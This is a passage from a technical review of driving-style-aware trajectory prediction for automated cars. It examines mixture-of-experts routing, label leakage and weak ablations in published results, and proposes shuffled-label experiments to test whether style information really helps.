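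Suppose the automated car is planning to cross the other car's lane 35 metres ahead of that car. The averaged prediction of 32.7 metres puts the other car 2.3 metres short of the crossing point, but the mixture gives a 30% chance that it will have reached that point. The mean of the mixture is also 32.7 metres, so a planner that uses only the mean misses that 30% chance.

The choice also affects what the experts learn. Say the oncoming car actually travels 39 metres. A model trained on the squared error of its average has an error of 6.3 metres, and training adjusts both experts in proportion to their weights. It therefore raises the cautious expert's prediction more than twice as much as the aggressive expert's, but it raises both, even though the aggressive expert was exactly right. After many such corrections, the experts' predictions may be sensible only when combined.

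If the mixture is instead trained to give the observed distance a high probability, the size of each expert's correction depends on how well that expert explains the observation. At 39 metres, the aggressive expert gets almost all the credit and needs no correction, so the cautious expert's prediction stays at 30 metres. The router learns to give the aggressive expert more weight in similar situations. This competition makes the experts specialise.

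A mixture-of-experts model still tends to predict an in-between path if it averages its experts' outputs at the end. *D3-MoE* describes such a path as a "half-committed motion between yielding and overtaking".

### Hard, soft and top-k routing

A router usually calculates a score sₖ for each expert and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, wₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Soft routing uses all the weights, and hard routing keeps only the expert with the largest weight. Top-k routing keeps the k largest weights and rescales them to add up to 1.

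Suppose three style experts predict that a driver will travel 30, 34 and 39 metres, and the router gives them weights of 55%, 30% and 15%. Soft routing keeps all three predictions. Top-2 routing keeps the first two and rescales their weights to 65% and 35%, while hard routing keeps only the 30-metre prediction and gives it a weight of 100%. The rescaling matters for safety because the output doesn't show that the router had given a 15% chance to the driver travelling 39 metres.

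The usual reason for dropping experts is to save computation. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the design, lists language models such as DeepSeek-V3, which runs only eight of its 256 routed experts for each token, plus one shared expert that always runs, and so activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. A motion predictor with three small style experts would save far less by dropping two of them. Wan and colleagues give another reason for hard routing: it avoids averaging the experts' outputs. It does, but a mixture of distributions also avoids this, without discarding any futures.

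*DeltaForge* (2026), a driving model for several domains, combines its experts even earlier. It takes a weighted sum of the top k experts' parameters and runs the resulting network. It also keeps the weights fixed for an entire path, on the grounds that every point on the path depends on the same scene and vehicle dynamics. The same argument would apply to driving style if style stays constant for a few seconds. A style router that chose experts again at every step could predict a path that is cautious for the first second and aggressive for the next.

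### How routers learn, and why experts go unused

The simplest approach is to train the router and the experts together on the prediction error, but this often goes wrong. As Pan and colleagues explain, experts that the router selects more often early on get more training, so they improve faster and are selected even more. In the worst case, known as routing collapse, a few experts handle all the inputs and the others never learn anything useful.

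One remedy is to add random noise to the scores during training, so that an expert with a score close to the highest is sometimes selected. Another, called expert-choice routing, assigns each expert the inputs that score highest for it. This balances the workload perfectly but suits road traffic poorly, because the most important vehicle may not be assigned to any expert.

The most common remedy is an extra penalty for uneven use, proportional to

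N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of inputs that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With three experts and one active at a time, this equals 1 if the router uses them equally and 3 if one expert takes everything.

Equal use may be the wrong target for driving style. In the clusters of Xu and colleagues, 61% of drivers are aggressive, 31% neutral and 7% timid. A router that sorted these drivers correctly and with full confidence would score about 1.42, so the penalty would push it to send some aggressive drivers to the timid expert. Pan and colleagues warn that, in general, a large penalty degrades a model's performance, and the problem is presumably worse when the true groups are this uneven.

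A developer can instead tell the router during training which expert should handle each input. Wan and colleagues did this with five experts for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. They tested the driving in simulation on 220 short routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark:

| Model | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no experts | 60.73 | 30.91% |
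| Five experts, router trained without scenario labels | 59.23 | 29.09% |
| Five experts, router trained on scenario labels | 62.38 | 32.27% |
| The same, plus a general-purpose expert | 65.39 | 37.73% |

Adding only experts made the driving slightly worse. Adding the labels as well led to a modest net improvement, and the largest improvement came from an expert trained on all the data, which the model uses when the router's confidence is low.

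Even with labels, the model chose the give-way expert only 0.23% of the time on recorded validation data. The router correctly identified only 2.87% of the give-way samples and sent 62% of them to the overtaking expert. Wan and colleagues blame the small share of give-way scenes in the dataset, 3.2%, and the car's single forward-facing camera, which can't see vehicles approaching from behind. A style router could easily have similar problems, with few aggressive drivers to learn from and only a few seconds of evidence about each one.

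The general-purpose expert didn't help much in the give-way scenes, where it took over only 6.7% of the time. It takes over when the normalised entropy of the router's probabilities, which runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for equal probabilities, reaches 0.5. If the router gives 80% to one expert and 5% to each of the other four, the entropy is 0.48, so the general-purpose expert doesn't take over. In the give-way scenes the router was usually wrong but usually confident, and a threshold on its uncertainty can't catch confident mistakes.

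### Which models route by other drivers' style?

The most direct design puts a separate output network for each style label on top of a shared layer, as in the 2020 predictor of Xing, Lv and Cao. The method of Xu and colleagues is similar but uses three sets of car-following parameters instead of the networks. The model in *Personalized trajectory inference framework integrating driving behavior recognition and temporal dependency learning* (Yang, Cao and Fang, 2025) also classifies driving style before making its prediction.

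Training a separate network for each style divides up the training data. If Xu and colleagues had done this, the timid network would have had fewer than 60 of their 833 pairs of cars to learn from. The shared layer in the 2020 design helps because it learns from every driver, and only the output networks are limited to a share of the data.

The bigger weakness is the hard switch between networks. In the headway example from the previous section, one observation left a 45% chance that the driver was aggressive, but a model that routes by the most likely label would use only the cautious network. The model could instead run all the networks as a mixture, weighted by the style probabilities, which would take little computation with two or three small networks. The quality of those probabilities would then matter much more, because they would directly affect the forecast.

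Most mixture-of-experts driving models divide the work by something other than style. *Flash* (2022) predicts the motion of other vehicles with 20 small experts. Four handle vehicles that stay in lane, divided by the number of vehicles ahead, and 16 handle lane changes, divided by the numbers of vehicles ahead and alongside. *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate* (2019) trains its experts on three classes of manoeuvre. *GEMINUS* has experts for different scenarios in which the automated car itself has to drive.

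Some papers use "mixture of experts" to mean only a network with several output paths. *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan* (Pini, Perone and colleagues, 2022) uses one network that returns several possible paths, with probabilities, for the automated car and for every other road user. Each "expert" is a learned vector that makes the network produce one of the paths. Winner-takes-all training corrects only the path closest to what really happened, with some allowance for its probability. This keeps the paths from all converging on the average. The model doesn't estimate anyone's style, although Pini and colleagues found that its paths corresponded to different driving profiles.

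Their planner checks the car's candidate paths for collisions only against the most probable path of each other road user, so keeping several futures isn't enough by itself. In the example with 30 and 39 metres, the model would output the 39-metre future, but the planner wouldn't check for collisions with it.

Most designs that choose an expert by the driving style of other vehicles are simple. They classify the style, then switch to the corresponding expert. The more sophisticated routers come from related problems such as pedestrian prediction, planning and simulation, so the evidence for them applies only partly to predicting other vehicles' motion.

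### Experts for rare cases

Mercurius, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) designed *AMEND* to improve predictions for unusual pedestrians. Everyday movement dominates the recordings, so a single network learns mainly from easy cases. *AMEND* predates most of the designs here, but it reports how often the router picks the best expert, a measurement many later papers lack.

One mixture-of-experts method uses the encoder of an existing predictor, Trajectron++ EWTA, to turn each recorded scene into a vector. It then sorts the vectors into three clusters with k-means and assigns one expert to each cluster. Because each vector covers nearby people as well as the pedestrian's own track, a cluster can reflect a kind of interaction as well as a speed or direction.

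Each expert trains on all the data, but with different emphasis. Training weights an error by 1 + α if the scene is from the expert's own cluster and by 1 − α otherwise. With α = 0 all the experts train identically, and with α = 1 each learns only from its own cluster. At α = 0.5, an expert's own scenes count three times as much as the rest. This compromise is useful for rare groups, such as timid drivers, because an expert with few examples of its own can still learn from other scenes how people generally move.

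Mercurius and colleagues trained the router last. For every training scene, they ranked the experts by average displacement error and by final displacement error, added the two ranks, and trained the router to pick the expert with the lowest total. At prediction time, the router scores the experts and the model runs only the one with the highest score, so a model with three experts needs little more computation than a model with one.

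The model used 3.2 seconds of each pedestrian's movement to make 20 predictions of the next 4.8 seconds. On the hardest 1% of cases, the minFDE fell from 0.89 metres for the original predictor to 0.75, a 16% improvement. Over all cases, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 metres. The 97th-percentile error also fell, from 1.18 to 1.11 metres, so the gains on hard cases didn't simply shift large errors to other cases. FEND, an earlier method without a router, had a slightly lower reported minFDE on the hardest 1%, at 0.74 metres.

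The router was poor at selecting experts. It picked the one with the lowest average error 39% of the time and the one with the lowest final error 37% of the time, while random choice among the three would succeed 33% of the time. Random choice may also be too weak a baseline, because always using the expert that is most often best could beat 33% too.

The model can improve even with a router that is barely better than chance, probably because the experts are fairly similar. All of them train on all the data, so the second-best expert is often almost as good as the best, and a wrong choice makes the prediction only slightly worse. That is reassuring for this design but not for style experts in general, because the more sharply a cautious and an aggressive expert differ, the more a right choice helps and a wrong one hurts.

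### A router that learns from recorded movement

*D3-MoE* shows how large that loss can be. It plans the automated car's own path. Five of its experts specialise in steering, from sharp left to sharp right, and three specialise in speed (braking, cruising or accelerating). One router picks a steering expert and another picks a speed expert, both using hard routing.

Nobody labels the training data by hand. The method measures how each recorded path continued, using the change in heading and the largest sideways shift for steering, and the average speed and acceleration for speed. It runs k-means on each pair of measurements, with one cluster per expert, and gives every path a soft label, which is a set of probabilities over the clusters:

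ŷₖ = exp(−dₖ²/2κ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2κ)

Here dₖ is the distance from the path to the centre of cluster k, measured in that cluster's standard deviations. A larger κ makes the labels softer, spreading probability more evenly across the clusters. For example, if a path lies 0.5 standard deviations from the cruising cluster, 1.5 from accelerating and 3 from braking, its label with κ = 1 is 72% cruising, 27% accelerating and 1% braking. With κ = 4, the label is 47%, 37% and 16%. The router learns to reproduce these probabilities from the camera images and the car's current state.

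A soft label represents borderline cases better than a hard one, since a car that is gently speeding up doesn't have to count as fully "accelerating". The labels come from future movement but are used only as training targets, so there is no label leakage. The same method would suit a router for other drivers' style.

In *D3-MoE*, style is a separate setting for the automated car. The model produces an aggressive, a normal and a conservative path for every scene, and a passenger's preference or a scoring module selects one. The normal style imitates the recorded driving. The researchers made the aggressive examples by speeding up recorded paths by 5 to 25%, within speed limits and what the bends allow, and the conservative ones mainly by slowing the car and widening gaps. Because the researchers constructed these two styles, they contain no information about how aggressive or conservative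 drivers actually behave.

The tests use a score out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. The full model's normal style scored 88.2. The same model scored 87.8 without experts. It scored 86.9 with experts but without the soft labels. As in *GEMINUS*, using experts with an unsupervised router was worse than using no experts.

The researchers then switched off the routers and made the model use one fixed pair of experts in every scene. The 15 possible pairs scored between 22.2 and 76.1. Any realistic router would do much better, because it would be right at least some of the time, so these scores exaggerate the harm from ordinary misrouting. Good routing to specialised experts gained 0.4 points over having no experts, far less than the 12 or more points lost by using a fixed pair.

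Keeping several styles raised the score more than using experts did. Choosing the best of the three paths in each scene raised it to 91.3. The aggressive path was the best in 52% of scenes, even though that style had the lowest average score.

### Styles as fixed sets of experts

A third kind of router lets the number of active experts vary. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, simulate human drivers at intersections so that developers can test automated cars against them. At each time step, the model summarises the traffic visible to the simulated driver, leaving out vehicles hidden behind others. Each expert has its own routing vector and activation threshold. The model activates an expert if the cosine similarity between its routing vector and the summary exceeds that threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two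 vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose three experts have similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 and thresholds of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The first two exceed their thresholds and become active. If they predict that the car will move 1.4 and 0.8 metres in the next step, the model predicts the average, 1.1 metres. Both count equally, even though the first matches the situation much better. If one active expert predicts that the car will yield and the other that it will go, the model predicts something in between.

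The number of experts also changes during training. When no expert is active, the formula predicts zero movement, which is a poor guess for a car in traffic. The method collects these situations and adds a new expert whose routing vector points in their average direction, with a threshold of zero. It also removes any expert that received no inputs over the same period. This could delete an expert for a rare kind of driver if no such driver appeared in that time.

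After training, a style is a particular set of experts that stays active for a whole simulated run, whatever happens in the traffic. In one comparison with the same scene and history, one style took a wide turn at higher speed and another took a tighter turn more slowly. Fixing the set makes sense in a simulator, where a test needs a consistent driver, but a predictor on the road that fixed its experts after briefly observing a driver could not correct a mistake.

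The last stage uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make small corrections to the simulated movements. The reward depends on five features of how two vehicles interact: the time to collision and the relative speed when a driver starts adjusting speed, the same two quantities when the adjustment ends, and how long the adjustment lasts. Hu and colleagues also test the model by comparing the distributions of these five features in simulated and real traffic. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each feature, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical. SMART is an earlier traffic simulator that generates movement one token at a time, much as a language model generates text.

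| Model | Time to collision, start | Relative speed, start | Duration | Time to collision, end | Relative speed, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All interactions** | | | | | |
| Full model | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.254 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| SMART | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.423 | 0.057 | 0.214 |
| Without the style module | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.274 | 0.162 | 0.194 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.121 | 0.174 | 0.717 | 0.133 | 0.657 |
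| With a different reinforcement method (PPO) | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.572 | 0.159 | 0.157 |
| Trained only at another intersection | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.313 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| The same, after one pass through local data | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.298 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| **Interactions with a blocked view** | | | | | |
| Full model | 0.103 | 0.164 | 0.317 | 0.144 | 0.127 |
| SMART | 0.136 | 0.175 | 0.526 | 0.154 | 0.199 |
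| Without hiding blocked vehicles | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.646 | 0.149 | 0.202 |

Over all interactions, the full model's divergence was 40 to 87% lower than SMART's. The displacement errors were much closer: the full model had an ADE of 0.57 metres and an FDE of 0.98 metres, compared with 0.59 and 1.05 metres for SMART. Two models can therefore predict where cars go with almost equal accuracy and still differ a great deal in how realistically the cars interact.

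Removing the style module made all five features less realistic, though it hardly affected the duration. This is decent evidence that the experts help. But the model with experts and no reinforcement learning did worse than SMART on every feature, so the experts alone don't explain the advantage over SMART. Reinforcement learning seems to account for a large part of it.

The comparison with SMART is less impressive because the new model was trained with a reward based on the same five features as the test, and SMART was not. SMART also ran with placeholder map inputs instead of the real road layout. The new model was given the position each car is heading for, which a predictor on the road would never have. The main results come from a single intersection. They support the idea that experts can capture different ways of interacting, but they don't show that a router could identify a real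 driver's way of interacting.

### Style without a router

A model can use style without experts. Zheng and colleagues treat style as a conditioning variable, an extra input alongside the vehicle's track and surroundings. Typically, the network converts the style label into a list of learned numbers, called a style embedding, and processes every vehicle through the same layers. Earlier predictors they review fed a style label into generative networks, which can produce several paths for one vehicle.

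In *D3-MoE*, for example, a small network converts the style embedding into scales γ and shifts β for the main network's internal features, so that a feature h becomes γh + β. If h responded to the gap ahead, an aggressive style could shrink γ, and a small gap would then have less effect on the predicted path.

Embeddings have practical advantages over routing. Every example trains all the layers, so a rare style doesn't depend on a handful of examples, and no expert can go unused. The input can also be a list of style probabilities, such as 55%, 30% and 15%, so the model doesn't have to pick one style. But the network can learn to ignore the embedding if style rarely helps, and it's harder to see what the style changed. A model that outputs only one path will also still tend towards the average when the style is uncertain.

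The driving-style-adaptive (DSA) framework of Wen and colleagues represents driving style in the shape of the predicted path. It has a set of basis functions for each style, which are simple curves that add up to a path. It adjusts the degree of these functions and how it combines them. A higher-degree polynomial, for instance, allows more changes of speed or direction.

The yellow-light example from the first section shows how compact such a description can be. The braking driver's distance after t seconds is close to 14t − 1.75t², which describes a car that starts at 14 m/s and brakes steadily at 3.5 m/s². The other driver's is close to 14t + 0.4t², a gentle acceleration of 0.8 m/s². The formulas differ only in the t² coefficient, which an engineer can read directly as braking or acceleration. Wen and colleagues also present insight into how a prediction came about as a benefit of their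 framework.

The DSA paper reports that DSA was more accurate than state-of-the-art methods on public datasets of real traffic. It also describes DSA as the first systematic integration of varied driving behaviour into trajectory prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the style-specific networks of 2020 unless "systematic" is defined narrowly enough to exclude them.

Basis functions alone don't avoid the averaging problem. If a model weighted the braking curve by 0.7 and the accelerating curve by 0.3 and added them, the predicted car would be 38 metres along after four seconds, 8 metres past the stop line and still moving at about 5 m/s. To represent both drivers, the model has to return the two curves as separate paths, each with its own probability.

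## How much does knowing the style improve the predictions?

Published improvements range from nothing to about a third, but the largest figures mostly reflect something other than style. *Advanced trajectory prediction framework integrating diverse driving styles for autonomous vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a root-mean-square error (RMSE) five seconds ahead that is 34.12% lower than that of "conventional methods" on NGSIM. Its predictor also has a new network architecture, so the improvement can't all be credited to style. To isolate the effect of style, researchers have to compare the same predictor with and without style information.

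### Separate networks for each style

Yang and colleagues built DS-TCTM, which has three identical recurrent networks, one each for conservative, moderate and "radical" drivers. Each vehicle goes to one network, the simplest form of hard routing. The style label depends on how much the vehicle's acceleration varies and on its average headway. Driving in free-flowing traffic gets a weight of 0.6, slow traffic 0.3 and congestion 0.1, because drivers in a queue have little choice about how to drive.

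The tests used highD and Ubiquitous Traffic Eyes, a dataset of more than 100,000 vehicles. The table gives prediction errors in metres at five seconds. TCTM is the version of the model without style, and STA-LSTM is a recurrent network with attention and no style label.

| Model | RMSE, Ubiquitous Traffic Eyes | RMSE, highD | FDE, Ubiquitous Traffic Eyes | FDE, highD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent network | 6.87 | 5.97 | 6.99 | 8.68 |
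| TCTM | 5.39 | 3.15 | 3.46 | 5.44 |
| STA-LSTM | 3.49 | 3.29 | 3.84 | 5.58 |
| DS-TCTM | 4.46 | 2.76 | 3.41 | 5.38 |

Going by the RMSE, style reduces the error by 17% on the first dataset and 12% on highD. However, Yang and colleagues credit TCTM to a separate 2019 paper, so it may differ from their model in more than style. STA-LSTM, which doesn't use style, clearly beats DS-TCTM on the first dataset. The 35.8% reduction in the abstract is close to the gap between DS-TCTM and the basic recurrent network, so it is even weaker evidence of style's effect.

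The FDE fell by only about 1% on both datasets, which is odd because at five seconds both RMSE and FDE should measure how far the predicted endpoint is from the real one. At one second, the RMSE on the first dataset is 0.11 metres and the FDE is 2.90 metres, which is impossible under the usual definitions unless the two are in different units.

The likelihood results, which measure how much probability a model gave to what really happened, have a similar problem. Of the 40 values for the first dataset, 34 match the highD table to two decimal places, including all five for DS-TCTM. Two sets of recordings from different roads would not produce so many matches, so at least one table is probably wrong. Yang and colleagues also give no results by style, so readers can't tell whether the network for radical drivers predicts their motion any better.

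The labels are a bigger concern. To label a vehicle's driving style, Yang and colleagues calculate the variation in its acceleration over its "total observation time", which appears to include the seconds the model has to predict. They don't describe a separate test label based only on past movement. If the tests used the same labels, the model received information about the movement it was supposed to predict, which is label leakage.

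A label with only three possible values can still leak enough information about the future to reduce prediction error substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one car in ten is about to brake and will end up 25 metres short of where it would otherwise have been. A predictor that can't distinguish these cars from the rest has an RMSE of at least 7.5 metres. Suppose also that braking makes their acceleration vary more, so that they all get the "radical" label, along with an equal number of cars that don't brake. With the label, the best possible RMSE falls to 5.6 metres, a 25% improvement. All of that improvement comes from narrowing down which cars are about to brake, and none from information about drivers' habits.

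There may be a second leak. Yang and colleagues split 1.8 million trajectories from the first dataset into training, validation and test sets, but the dataset has only a little over 100,000 vehicles, so the trajectories are probably short pieces of longer tracks. Unless all the pieces from each vehicle went into the same set, the model may have trained on parts of the same journeys it was tested on. This would help TCTM too, but it could help the three-network model more, because three networks have more capacity to memorise than one.

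Fan and colleagues' style label, which uses only past movement, had a much smaller effect. Their best result reduced the five-second error from 4.60 metres to 4.37, but not all of that improvement is due to style. The "no style" figures are identical to those for CS-LSTM, an earlier predictor that represents neighbouring vehicles on a grid with cells of fixed length, whereas Fan and colleagues' model adjusts the cells to the length of the vehicle. With fixed cells, its error was 4.48 metres, so the grid accounts for about half the improvement and style for at most 0.12 metres, or 2.6%.

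The improvement from knowing the style may be within the noise. The error was 4.43 metres with a 13-second observation window, 4.63 with 14 seconds and 4.50 with 15 seconds. One extra second shouldn't make a style label useless and another second make it useful again, so the variation between training runs is probably about as large as the effect of style. Other choices mattered far more. Changing the grid alone moved the error between 3.90 and 5.69 metres.

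### Style as an extra input

Zheng and colleagues added style to Motion Transformer (MTR), a widely used predictor, instead of training separate networks. Their method classifies each vehicle with the TDBM matrix, then assigns it to a finer cluster within its style. The style, the cluster and whether the vehicle is on a highway together select a learned vector, which the method adds to the network's internal features. In the "early" version the vector goes into the encoder, which processes the scene, and in the "late" version it goes into the decoder, which produces the paths. The results on nuScenes were:

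| Vehicles | Model | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | MTR | 1.673 | 4.501 | 0.669 |
| All | Early style | 1.612 | 4.048 | 0.552 |
| All | Late style | 1.559 | 4.139 | 0.524 |
| "Reckless" | MTR | 1.686 | 4.541 | 0.671 |
| "Reckless" | Early style | 1.630 | 4.090 | 0.559 |
| "Reckless" | Late style | 1.566 | 4.158 | 0.524 |
| "Threatening" | MTR | 0.700 | 1.629 | 0.500 |
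| "Threatening" | Early style | 0.393 | 1.066 | 0.000 |
| "Threatening" | Late style | 1.103 | 2.798 | 0.500 |

Overall minFDE fell by 10% with early style. Zheng and colleagues conclude that early style generalises slightly better than late style, especially for "threatening" drivers, whose miss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.

That last result is worth almost nothing, because the table implies that there were very few such drivers. The overall minFDE is an average over the two groups. For MTR, if p is the share of "threatening" vehicles, then

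1.629p + 4.541(1 − p) = 4.501

which gives p ≈ 0.014. The smallest test set that reproduces all the rounded miss rates has 145 vehicles, two of them "threatening". In that case the fall from 0.5 to 0 is a single vehicle. A model that really missed half of all such vehicles would still get two out of two right a quarter of the time. A larger test set could produce the same rounded figures, but the share would still be between 1 and 2%. Without the "threatening" group, the case for early style is weak, since late style had the lower miss rate and minADE.

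If nearly 99% of the test vehicles are labelled "reckless", the label can't be what improves their predictions, because it barely distinguishes them from the rest. The 10% fall in minFDE for this group must come from the finer clusters, the highway distinction, the extra parameters or chance. The finer clusters might capture something like style, but they might equally capture whether a car is currently moving fast or slowing down.

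MTR also did unusually badly in this experiment, missing two thirds of the vehicles. In *UniTraj* (2024), a framework for comparing predictors, MTR had a minFDE of 1.55 metres and a miss rate of 0.16 for vehicles in the Waymo data. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that the nuScenes baseline may have been poorly trained, which would make it easy to improve on.

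*Multi-Modal Attention Networks for Driving Style-Aware Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest effect of adding style to a modern predictor. Its model, DSG-TP, predicts six paths for each vehicle in Argoverse. A Gaussian mixture gives every training vehicle a probability of being conservative, moderate or aggressive. The network learns to estimate these probabilities from the two seconds of observed movement and uses its estimates to predict the paths. It doesn't receive the mixture's probabilities at test time, so they can't reveal the movement it has to predict.

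Adding the component that recognises driving behaviour reduced the minFDE by 18.7%, the minADE by 11.2% and the miss rate by 9.7%. But the component also makes the network considerably larger, adding several recurrent layers and an attention mechanism, and it receives estimates of speed, acceleration and jerk, whereas the rest of the model starts from positions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether recognising style caused the improvement, because the component might do just as well if it were trained without style labels.

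A second ablation is more informative about the labels. In training, Ding and colleagues multiply each vehicle's error by

w = N / (B · N_b)

where N is the number of vehicles, B is the number of styles and N_b is the number of vehicles with the same style. With three styles, a vehicle from a group that makes up 10% of the data gets a weight of 3.3, and one from a group that makes up 60% gets 0.56. Without these weights the minADE was 2.6% worse, the minFDE 4.7% worse and the miss rate 12.3% worse. Changing the weights doesn't add any parameters, so extra capacity can't explain this result. Style labels may therefore be useful for deciding which examples deserve more attention in training, and a predictor that uses them only in this way never has to guess anyone's style on the road.

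DSG-TP's most striking results are for difficult scenes, where the final error in lane changes fell by 36.0%. The method of choosing these scenes exaggerates the gain. Ding and colleagues took scenes from the 20% where the baseline model did worst, then compared the two models on them. If two predictors are equally good overall but make their worst mistakes in different scenes, the second will look better on the scenes where the first did worst. Some of the 36% must come from this effect, and there is no way to tell how much.

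DSG-TP was also tested on 1,830 cases of emergency braking and 2,093 sharp turns, which avoids the problem because the cases were selected by manoeuvre. Its errors were significantly lower in both than those of HiVT-128, an established predictor. But HiVT-128 is a different network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the style.

### Which drivers benefit

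The cleanest comparison comes from a paper on planning drone flights over traffic. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity-aware risk-adaptive trajectory planning for UAVs in air-ground multi-agent interaction*, predict how cars below the drone will move using the full velocity difference model, a car-following formula:

a = α[V(Δx) − v] + κΔv

where a is the driver's acceleration, v is the speed, Δx is the distance to the car ahead, Δv is the relative speed, and V(Δx) is the speed the driver would like at that distance. The parameter α sets how quickly the driver corrects towards the preferred speed, and κ sets how strongly the driver reacts to the car ahead pulling away or closing in.

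They divided 735 three-second windows from 51 vehicles in the NGSIM data into three styles. They then fitted α and κ separately for each style and, for comparison, once for all three styles together, keeping everything else the same.

| Style | Windows | α and κ for the style | Position RMSE, shared parameters (m) | Position RMSE, style's own parameters (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 252 | 0.31 and 0.18 | 1.18 | 1.10 | −7% |
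| Standard | 372 | 0.38 and 0.22 | 1.36 | 1.37 | +1% |
| Aggressive | 111 | 0.53 and 0.33 | 1.68 | 1.49 | −11% |

The shared parameters, 0.394 and 0.274, are close to those for the standard drivers, so the standard drivers gain nothing from having their own. The conservative and aggressive drivers are further from the average and gain more, as one would expect if the style labels capture real differences in how drivers respond. An overall figure can hide this benefit. When the groups are weighted by their number of windows, the overall RMSE is about 1.36 metres with shared parameters and 1.30 with separate ones, an improvement of only 4%.

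The evidence is limited, however. Each vehicle contributed about 14 windows, so the 111 aggressive windows represent about eight vehicles' worth of driving. Wang and colleagues don't mention testing the parameters on vehicles left out of the fitting, and separate parameters will always fit the data used to set them at least as well as shared ones. With only two parameters per style, this shouldn't account for an 11% reduction in position error. A more serious possibility is that the labels and the errors come from the same seconds of driving. "Aggressive" may then describe what the driver was doing in that window rather than a habit that carries over to the next one.

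Wang and colleagues report 96% accuracy for their style classifier, but that figure doesn't show how much knowing the style improves the predictions. The classifier learned to reproduce cluster labels from the same six features that had defined the clusters, so it was bound to do well. Even so, it put four of the 33 aggressive test windows in the standard group.

The benefit of knowing a vehicle's driving style may also depend on the styles of nearby drivers. Zhang and colleagues found on highD that the mix of driving styles around a vehicle affects how accurately their model predicts its motion. If so, labelling only the predicted vehicle leaves out part of the effect.

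### What a large predictor may already know

All these improvements have a rival explanation. Every label that a car could calculate on the road comes from movement it has already observed, and the predictor usually observes the same movement. If x is the observed scene, s a style label calculated from x, and y the future path, then

p(y | x, s) = p(y | x)

because anyone who has x can work out s. In principle the label adds no information at all, and a sufficiently good network would predict equally well without it.

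In practice a label can still lower the error. It can provide a useful summary of the movement that the network would otherwise have to learn, which helps most when training data are scarce. It can add information about movement from before the network's input begins, as the label of Fan and colleagues does. It can also leak information about the future movement that the network is supposed to predict. Or the improvement may come entirely from the layers and parameters added along with the label.

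Predictors do seem to learn the ingredients of style. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read properties of a vehicle's movement from the internal features of three predictors, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. The probes identified with high accuracy whether a vehicle was accelerating, decelerating or holding its speed, and whether its speed was low, moderate or high, although the predictors had never been trained to report these categories.

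The probes alone don't prove that the networks use this information. Taş and Wagner therefore took the difference between the internal features of decelerating and accelerating vehicles and added it to the features of other vehicles. The predicted paths changed accordingly and remained feasible, so the information does affect the forecast. They didn't test style itself, and a network can represent that a car is braking without representing that its driver usually brakes late. But most style labels summarize speed and acceleration, which are evidently already available to the network.

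This would explain why style helps simple predictors more than complex ones. A car-following formula doesn't use what the driver did three seconds ago, so earlier behaviour can affect the prediction only through the style label. In the first-impression study, Xu and colleagues improved the predictions of such a formula by 24.4% by adding style. Style can add much less to a network that receives the whole observed track.

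### Testing with shuffled labels

Extra capacity can improve a model's predictions even when the way it divides inputs among experts means little. Most of the evidence comes from language models. *UniPool* (2026) tested models with learned routers by making the routing random in one layer at a time, and average accuracy on a set of tasks fell by only 1.2 points in one model and 1.6 in another. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) reports that a router frozen before training assigned text to experts in much the same way as a trained one, with only weak specialisation by topic. In motion prediction, the *AMEND* pedestrian predictor improved on hard cases even though its router was barely better than chance.

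On the other hand, the right labels can improve results. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) used text from clearly separate domains, and a reference router that assigned text to experts by domain beat every learned router in the comparison. Those conditions are much more favorable than the ones a style-aware predictor faces, because driving styles overlap heavily.

A simple experiment would separate the two explanations. A researcher trains the style-aware model as usual, then trains an identical model after shuffling the style labels among the vehicles. Each vehicle keeps its random label throughout, and the share of each style stays the same. The second model has the same number of parameters and experts, but its labels carry no information about driving style. If it predicts equally well, the original gain did not come from knowing the style.

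With separate experts, a comparison against shuffled style labels alone would overstate the benefit of knowing the style. Each expert in the shuffled model gets a random third of the drivers, so it learns roughly what a single network would learn, but may do worse because it has only a third of the data. A fair test therefore also needs a single network as large as all the experts together. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023), a study of routing outside driving, includes all the necessary comparisons: experts chosen by a known label, experts chosen at random, and a single expert with as many parameters as the whole set.

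For a predictor with three style experts, the results might look like this (the errors are invented):

| Model | Style labels | Relative size | Error at 5 seconds (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | None | 1 | 5.0 |
| One larger network | None | 3 | 4.6 |
| Three experts | Shuffled | 3 | 4.9 |
| Three experts | Real | 3 | 4.5 |

The larger network gets nearly all the benefit of style labels without using them. For a developer who could build that network, the labels would improve predictions by only 0.1 metres, or 2%, rather than the 10% found by comparing only the first and last rows. The labels do carry information, since the real ones beat the shuffled ones by 0.4 metres.

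The labels need to be shuffled more than once, because results vary between training runs. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026), on an unrelated problem, refitted its model to 1,000 shuffled versions of the data and found that none matched the original result. That many runs would take a lot of compute for a large predictor, but 19 would be enough for a conventional significance test, because if the labels had no bearing on the predictions, the real ones would beat all 19 shuffles only one time in 20.

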